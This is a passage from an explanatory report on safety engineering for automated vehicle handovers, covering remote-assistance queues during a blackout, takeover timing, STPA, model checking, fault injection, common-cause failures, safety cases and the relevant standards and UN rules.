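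It also removes a safeguard. A car may ask for confirmation because it can't tell whether a signal is dark or its camera has missed the light. Knowing that the district has no power makes a dark signal much more likely, but a generator could be keeping the signals running at a single crossing, and the car would still need to recognise a red light there.

Waymo does not say how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited, how many stopped, or whether any lost their connection when the cellular networks failed. If any did, the power cut caused a common-cause failure, because it made those cars need help and also kept them from getting it.

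### How many remote staff a fleet needs

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can build up. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, each car sends one request every 10 minutes, and a member of staff needs 30 seconds to answer it. The average number of busy staff is

cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request = 500 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 25

The company needs more than 25 people because requests don't arrive evenly. If the cars get into difficulty independently of each other, the number that need help at any moment has a standard deviation of about 5. A company with 40 staff could therefore handle demand three standard deviations above the average of 25, and its records from ordinary days would suggest that long queues almost never happen.

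Now a power cut triples the rate at which cars need help, so answering every request without delay would keep 75 staff busy. The 40 people on duty can answer 80 requests a minute. With 500 cars, each car gets an answer only every 6.25 minutes. In that time it drives for 170 seconds, waits for 175 seconds and spends 30 seconds being helped. At any moment, about 270 of the 500 cars are standing still.

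The company would be wrong to plan as if the cars were independent, because all 500 have become uncertain for the same reason. The extra requests therefore arrive together and continue until the cause goes away. Hiring 75 people for a rare event would be expensive, and the queue forms faster than they can be called in. A better approach is to use one answer for many cars. If a staff member confirms that the signals at a crossing are dark, every car that approaches it in the next few minutes can use that information.

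Responding to cars one by one also fails when they block each other. Some of the stopped taxis in San Francisco were blocking other taxis, according to an analysis on the website of Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission said that month that they were looking into the blackout, according to the Cyprus Mail. The department was also working on rules to ensure that remote drivers meet high standards of safety and responsiveness. But standards for individual operators would not prevent a queue, because the delays in San Francisco came from the number of requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Philip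 Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University also argued that companies should meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which may damage roads and knock out networks when ambulances need to get through. A company could test for this by cutting off remote help to some of its cars on a closed course and checking whether they move out of the way on their own.

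### Better alerts or no sudden takeovers

Manufacturers can improve takeovers by helping people respond faster and more reliably, or by designing the vehicle so that safety doesn't depend on a sudden response.

The evidence supports alerting drivers with sound or vibration, which works faster than a visual signal, and tracking their eyes, which detects some inattention that a steering-wheel sensor misses. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. If it predicts 4 seconds for a driver looking at a fixed screen and 6 seconds for one holding a phone, a 3-second buffer would give them 7 and 9 seconds. The researchers consider this promising but say it needs further research. It is also limited because the car can request a takeover earlier only if it detects the problem earlier. In the SU7 crash, the car gave at most about four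 seconds' warning, whatever the driver was doing.

Strict attention monitoring will sometimes warn a driver who is already watching the road, and drivers may learn to ignore or defeat the warnings. Lenient monitoring annoys fewer drivers but lets more of them stop paying attention. Even perfect eye tracking would not have helped the crew of flight 447, who were looking at their instruments.

The case against relying on sudden takeovers is that automation often disengages in the situations that are also hardest for people. After a long period with nothing to do, the driver has to understand a complicated scene within seconds. The slowest few per cent of drivers matter as much as the average, because in a large fleet some of them will be at the wheel every day. If a fleet has a million takeovers a year and drivers respond too late in 1% of them, the cars have to handle 10,000 cases without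 help.

But designing cars to never need a sudden human takeover has drawbacks. A car that can always reach a safe stop needs better sensors, backup brakes and steering, and enough range to detect hazards in time, which brings it close to Level 4. Stopping in a live lane is also dangerous, and an alert driver who knows the road may do better than the car. Removing every system that depends on a person would also remove features such as lane keeping and emergency braking, which may prevent crashes that therefore never appear in crash data.

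How much a car can reasonably rely on its driver depends on how much time is available. It can rely on the driver for planned handovers, such as leaving the motorway, if it starts the handover early and can stop by itself when nobody responds. For hazards that appear within a few seconds, the car should be able to brake or stop without help, so that a driver's response can improve the outcome but isn't required. UN Regulation 157 largely follows this approach. Level 2 systems do not, because the driver is their only complete fallback. They therefore need much stricter checks on driver attention or tighter limits on where they work.

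Practice would help in either case. Drivers in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues were one second faster the second time they had to take over. But a more reliable car gives its driver fewer chances to practise, so manufacturers may have to create them, for example by planning occasional handovers on quiet roads.

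## Testing handovers and arguing that they are safe

The delivery van may drive well on its camera and on its radar, but testing each mode separately reveals little about the seconds when the van switches between them. Suppose the van has six modes: normal driving, camera only, radar only, waiting for help, remote driving and stopping. If each mode can change into any of the other five, there are 6 × 5 = 30 transitions. Switching away from the camera and switching back to it count as two transitions because they follow different rules and fail in different ways.

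Each transition can also happen at different speeds, in different weather and during another fault. With four speeds, five kinds of weather and ten fault states (no other fault, or one of nine), the 30 transitions produce 30 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 6,000 cases. Earlier switches also matter, because an integrator's value or a count of failed returns may carry over. There are 150 possible sequences of two transitions.

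Developers also have to test that the software blocks transitions that should never happen, such as a change from stopping to normal driving while the van is still moving. They can save effort with *pairwise testing*, in which every value of one factor occurs at least once with every value of each other factor. Here that takes at least 30 × 10 = 300 tests. These tests would include the switch from camera to radar in heavy spray, but might not include that switch in heavy spray at high speed, because that combines three factors.

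Passing every test also doesn't rule out failures in use. If *n* independent and representative tests produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 successful handovers, the rate could still be nearly 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Developers therefore also need methods for finding likely failures directly.

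### Hazard analysis with STPA

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands in a system instead of its breakable parts. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback, and then check each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the van's command "switch from camera to radar", the results might look like this:

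| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The van keeps steering by a fogged camera |
| The software gives it in the wrong situation | The van switches to a radar covered in ice |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The radar software takes over before it has received the list of road users |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The van returns to the camera in a short gap between fog patches |

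Next, the analysts look for reasons the software might do this. In the third case, the switching logic may get no feedback on whether the list has arrived. The analysts therefore require that the van select radar only after the radar software has confirmed that it has the list.

STPA can find hazards that arise without any component failing. Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's tracking history because its designers had written it to do so, so a search for broken components would have missed this hazard. Developers can also use STPA before they write any code.

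But STPA does not estimate how often a hazard will occur, and its results depend on what the analysts can imagine. A team at ispace could have listed "the software rejects a correct altitude" as an unsafe action without thinking that a crater rim could cause it. The company's landing simulations did not adequately represent the rim either.

### Model checking and mode confusion

A *model checker* is a program that checks every state a simplified model of a system can reach against a stated rule. If a state breaks the rule, the program prints the sequence of events that leads there. The van's mode logic has six modes and ten yes-or-no conditions, such as "radio link working", so it has at most 6 × 2¹⁰ = 6,144 states, which a computer can search almost instantly.

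John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied model checking to pilots and autopilots in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). He described both the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it as sets of modes and transitions. The model checker then searched for events after which the two no longer matched.

Rushby took his example from a simulator study in which a crew flying an MD-88 airliner on autopilot overshot an altitude. The captain had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot changed to a "capture" mode. A moment later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of capture mode and left nothing armed to stop the climb. The aircraft levelled off about 500 feet too high, after the captain noticed and stepped in. The autopilot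 worked as designed, but a pilot could reasonably expect the altitude setting to stay in force. Rushby found this sequence automatically with a model checker.

A similar search could expose a fault in the van's logic. Suppose the radio link fails during remote driving and the van begins to stop. Two seconds later the link recovers, and the rule "if the operator is connected, use remote driving" cancels the stop. But the operator let go of the controls after seeing the message "connection lost", so nobody is driving. Road tests would reveal this fault only if the link happened to recover while the van was stopping, whereas a model checker tries every order of events.

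The search covers only the model of the van. A model checker can prove that the van always selects radar when the camera's score falls below 0.5, but it can't prove that the score falls in fog. The checker also needs a correct description of what the operator believes, and Rushby presented his method as a tool for human-factors specialists, not as a replacement for them. With 40 yes-or-no conditions instead of ten, the model would have about 6.6 trillion possible states, so engineers have to simplify it and may leave out a detail that matters.

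### Fault injection

Fault injection tests the real software. Engineers deliberately corrupt or remove data while the system is running and record how it responds.

Matos (2025), in *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware in the CARLA driving simulator. The tests covered faults in five data sources: lidar, satellite positioning, and the accelerometer, gyroscope and orientation readings of an inertial unit. Each source either stopped sending data or became very noisy. Lidar noise, for example, moved each point by 2 to 10% of its distance, or 1 to 5 m for an object 50 m away. Each fault began at one of five locations on a city route, including a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, and lasted until the end of the run. Testing every combination of source, fault type and location took 50 runs.

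| Source of data | Silent | Very noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Gyroscope | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 departure from the lane or route, 1 timeout |
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |

A timeout means that the vehicle stayed in its lane and on its route without crashing, but did not reach its destination within three minutes. With noisy lidar, it stopped each time. In 25 control runs with only ordinary sensor noise, it always completed the route.

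When the lidar went silent, the vehicle kept driving until it hit something, even though a silent sensor should be the easier fault to detect. Matos describes the silent fault once as empty or constant data and once as a complete stop in messages. If the messages stopped, a simple timeout would have detected the fault. The vehicle had no other type of sensor to switch to, because Matos had left out the camera, whose traffic-light recognition was unreliable. The only safe handover was from driving to stopping, and it did not happen in any of the five runs.

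The good results for satellite positioning also call for caution, because the vehicle found its position mainly by matching lidar data to a map and hardly needed satellites on this route. The runs therefore do not show whether satellite positioning would work as a fallback. To test that, Matos would have had to disable the lidar matching before disturbing the satellite signal. He warns that satellites may matter more on open highways.

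Because the results for the noisy gyroscope varied, Matos repeated those tests five times at each place. All 25 extra runs failed, but in different ways, with 15 collisions, 6 departures from the lane or route and 4 timeouts. One run per case, as in the main experiment, can therefore give a misleading picture of how a system handles a fault.

The experiment used one map and one vehicle, and the faults began at places on the route rather than at changes of mode. This is a reasonable way to find out which sensors matter but an inefficient way to test handovers. Suppose a handover fails only if a second fault begins during the 0.2 seconds in which the radar software receives the list of road users. In a three-minute drive with one handover, a fault that begins at a random moment would fall within those 0.2 seconds about once in 900 runs. Engineers would need about 2,700 runs for a 95% chance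 of finding the problem.

If testers trigger the fault from the mode change itself, they can start it 0.1 seconds later in each run and cover a 2.4-second handover in about 25 runs. At least one run must start the fault within the vulnerable window. They can repeat the series with a delayed clock, a lost message or a radar that fails just as it takes over.

Fault injection can show that the complete software handles a particular fault badly, but only if someone thought to inject that fault, and its results depend on how realistic the faults are. Matos used random noise with an average of zero, whereas real lidar in rain also produces missing and false points. He left frozen readings, slow drift and short dropouts for later work, though his framework could be extended to include them.

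### Redundancy and common causes

A test of one sensor at a time can make redundancy look better than it is. Suppose the camera and radar each fail once in 1,000 *demands*, meaning occasions on which the van needs them. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Engineers call this share β (beta), and with *p* as each channel's failure rate, the joint rate is

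βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009

or about 5 in 100,000, roughly 50 times higher. If the camera fails, the probability that the radar has failed too is now about 5% instead of 0.1%.

The first term makes up 98% of the total, so most ways of adding redundancy barely reduce the joint rate. A third sensor with the same weakness would reduce it by less than 2%, while halving β would reduce it by almost half.

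| Shared cause | How it affects both channels | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Spray covers the camera lens and the bumper in front of the radar | Drive through the same spray with both and count joint losses |
| Power | A voltage drop restarts both sensors | Interrupt each power supply in turn |
| Clocks | A wrong correction gives both sensors' readings the wrong age | Shift the clock during a handover |
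| Maps | Both channels use an old map to decide where the lane is | Move a lane in the map |
| Training data | Neither network has learned to recognise an overturned lorry | Show both networks the same unfamiliar scenes |

Sensors can also fail together without sharing any part. Suppose heavy spray is present in 1% of demands, and each sensor fails in 5% of those. The rest of their failures occur in good weather, so each still fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if one sensor's failure in spray makes the other's no more likely, the joint rate is

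0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.000505² ≈ 0.000025

or 25 times the figure for full independence. An engineer who multiplied the two averages would miss this, because both sensors do most of their failing in the same few hours.

β is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below 5 in 100,000, the developers would need about 60,000 demands without a joint failure. They often have to estimate β from a checklist of shared parts and conditions instead, so a claimed joint rate of one in a million is suspect unless they explain why the failures should be independent.

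### A safety case for losing the camera

Developers combine these kinds of evidence in a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

The claim "loss of the camera does not lead to a collision" needs limits before anyone can test it. Suppose it applies to the van at up to 20 m/s with at least 60 m of view, and "loss" includes fog, dirt and frozen images as well as a dead camera. The backup controller needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, including its own delay, which leaves 10 m, or 0.5 seconds, for everything that happens before it takes over.

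| Sub-claim | Evidence | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the monitor recognises the loss within 0.3 seconds | Injected faults and recorded drives in fog, glare and dirt | The camera misses a visible car for a full second without an alarm |
| Timing: the backup is in control within 0.5 seconds of the loss | Measured times of the slowest handovers, with the computer under full load | A handover takes 0.6 seconds, so the van needs 62 m to stop |
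| State transfer: the radar software receives every tracked road user, with realistic uncertainty | Comparison of the lists before and after each switch | A cyclist disappears from the list at the switch |
| Fallback capability: the van can detect obstacles and stop using radar alone | Braking tests with the camera covered, and tests for shared causes | The radar does not detect a pedestrian standing in the lane |
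| Return: the van uses the camera again only when it is reliable | Model checking of the return rule and drives through patchy fog | The van returns to a camera that is still dirty |

The third column makes the argument easier to attack, because a single well-documented case can refute a limit of 0.3 seconds, while nobody can refute "the monitor is robust". In the Virginia Tech tests, a car needed about 15 minutes to report a covered radar, which would refute a similar limit claimed for that car.

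Some of these observations could turn up quickly. Radar is poor at distinguishing a pedestrian from a metal post beside her, so the fallback claim may be the weakest of the five. If that claim fails, the developers must add another sensor, lower the speed or narrow the claim. Narrowing it to "does not lead to a collision with another vehicle" might make it true, but the developers would then need a separate argument that the van is safe around pedestrians.

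The five sub-claims also have to hold at the same time. If each held in 99% of camera losses and the exceptions were independent, all five would hold in only about 95%. The van would lack the full protection in the other 5%, although not all of those cases would end in a collision. The developers must also check that the five sub-claims are enough to support the main claim. In this fragment, none of them covers the risk that the driver behind may hit the van when it brakes.

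### What the standards require

The same event falls under different standards depending on its cause. If the van loses its camera because a cable breaks, ISO 26262 applies, since it covers malfunctions. If fog blocks the view of a working camera, ISO 21448 applies, since it covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. If a neural network misreads a clear image, ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on the network itself.

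| Document | Edition or status | Degraded operation | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The safety case must cover faults and reduced modes without relying on a human supervisor | The developer must argue that mode changes are safe, but chooses the tests |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | The developer defines a safe state and a strategy for warnings and reduced operation | The system must respond to a fault before it can cause a hazard |
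| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | The developer identifies conditions that the function cannot handle and may restrict it there | Handing over to a driver is one possible measure, and the analysis must include foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | The developer sets safety requirements for AI components and their data, and monitors them in use | It gives evidence for parts of a handover, such as detection, but no separate test of the whole |
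| UN rules on automated driving systems | Global regulation adopted in June 2026, parallel UN Regulation No. 185 not yet in force in early December 2026 | The manufacturer must present a safety case | The rules cover the handover to a user and the automatic stop if the user does not respond |

Of the standards, ISO 26262 has the clearest time limit relevant to handovers. Its *fault-tolerant time interval* is the time from a fault to a possible hazard if no safety mechanism responds, which is close to the time budget for a handover. But the interval starts with a fault, so it doesn't cover fog degrading a sensor that works as designed. ISO 21448 covers fog but has no equally simple time limit, since visibility may fade over a minute. ISO 26262 also requires an analysis of dependent failures, including common-cause failures.

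UL 4600 has the broadest scope. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), it assumes that a vehicle drives without human supervision and without expecting a person to intervene in the driving. It suits the driverless van better than a Level 3 car. (For aircraft, the corresponding standard on runtime assurance is ASTM F3269.)

A developer can follow all of these documents and still neglect the transition, for example if one team handles broken cameras, another handles fog, and each assumes the other has tested the switch to radar. The switching logic often cannot distinguish a broken camera from fog, so it needs one set of tests that covers both.

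The UN rules come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. The global technical regulation, now GTR No. 26, becomes law only where a country adopts it. The United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave these countries six months to object. The regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

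Both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety argument than on fixed limits. UN Regulation 157 sets how many seconds a lane-keeping system must wait for its driver to take over, whereas the draft that Sidley summarises had no quantitative performance requirements. The draft required a safety case, audits of the company's safety management, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Authorities could ask for more tests if the evidence did not convince them.

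Some details of the rules for handovers depend on amendments proposed two weeks before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists these amendments. One would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback, redundancy, diversity of systems and any functions it switches off. Another would require them to document the limits of each simulation tool. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a company that sells vehicle security software, adds that a system with a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

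In September 2026, a UN working party was still reviewing the guidance on how to interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two more rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Field measures

A safety case rests on predictions about how the van will behave in use, and the fleet's records can contradict them. UL 4600 calls measures that are tied to claims in this way *safety performance indicators*. For the van, they could include the following:

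| Measure | How to calculate it | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Missed handovers | Camera losses without a switch, divided by all camera losses | Detection |
| Late handovers | Handovers that take longer than 0.5 seconds, divided by all handovers | Timing |
| False alarms | Switches away from a healthy camera per 1,000 km | Detection, if its threshold is too sensitive |
| Repeated switching | Returns to the camera that last less than 30 seconds, divided by all returns | Return |
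| Time in reduced modes | Time on radar alone, divided by total driving time | The assumption that the van rarely needs its fallback |

Missed handovers are the hardest to count, because the log is produced by the same monitor that missed the fog. Suppose the log shows 34 camera losses and a switch for each. Reviewers then check the recordings using weather data and a better perception model that is too slow to run in the van, and they find six more losses with no switch. The true rate of missed handovers is 6 in 40, or 15%, rather than the zero calculated from the log.

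If even 50 of 10,000 handovers take longer than 0.5 seconds, the timing claim is false, whatever the average is. The developers then need to know whether those 50 happened in thick fog at full speed or in a car park.

Spending more time in reduced modes than planned can undermine a safety case even if every component works as promised. Suppose the risk per hour is ten times higher on radar alone than in normal driving, and the developers accepted this because they expected the van to spend 1% of its time in that mode. Its average risk would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 times that of normal driving. If it actually spends 10% of its time on radar alone, the average risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times that of normal driving, which is 74% higher than planned.

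Some of these measures also trade off against each other. Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed handovers, and reducing repeated switching tends to increase the time spent in reduced modes. A company that reports only one measure from such a pair may be hiding that it improved that measure by worsening the other.

Regulators will receive some of this information under the UN rules, but perhaps not the most useful parts. Sidley explains that manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and must investigate and report safety-relevant events, such as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the vehicle needs one. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how to report such failures, points out that the rules do not require a report under this heading if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic while stopping. A van that stopped in a live lane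 just beyond a bend would count as a successful fallback unless another reporting rule applied, for example because of a crash.

The amendments proposed before the vote also require recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, this would have covered the period from the first radar detection to the impact. But it would not show that a camera had been getting worse for a minute, or that the system had switched unnecessarily three times in the previous kilometre. Developers who want to investigate handovers should therefore keep a much longer record of modes and monitor scores, which takes up far less storage than images.

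### Whether safety cases invite confirmation

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson called this confirmation bias and argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in STPA. The van's team, for example, could present a thousand successful switches in light fog as strong evidence without ever testing the switch with ice on the radar.

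The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that this safety case had missed the key dangers and was full of errors. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

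In the review, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. This suggests that he blamed how the companies and the military had used the method more than the method itself. Critics can answer that a method this easy to misuse needs strong safeguards.

One form of protection is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the argument, as Robin Bloomfield and Rushby propose in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers look for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it, and record how they dealt with each one. The refuting observations in the van's table serve this purpose only if someone tries to produce them. A team that listed "the radar does not detect a pedestrian" but tested only with cars could not find out whether this happens.

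Independent review also helps, because a safety report that nobody outside the company examines offers little protection against the company's own assumptions. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to submit safety self-assessment reports, and that it continuously evaluate those reports, including the plans for monitoring the vehicle's operator. It also asked Arizona to have a group of experts examine applications before granting test permits. Reviewers still depend on the evidence they receive, and few authorities have enough specialists to repeat a manufacturer's simulations.

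Defenders of safety cases also point out that fixed tests have a similar weakness. A manufacturer that knows the exact test can design the vehicle to pass it, and no list of tests will cover all 6,000 of the van's cases. But a failed test is much harder to explain away than a doubtful argument. For handovers, the regulator could require a safety case and also run tests, choosing some of the transitions, faults and moments itself without telling the manufacturer in advance.
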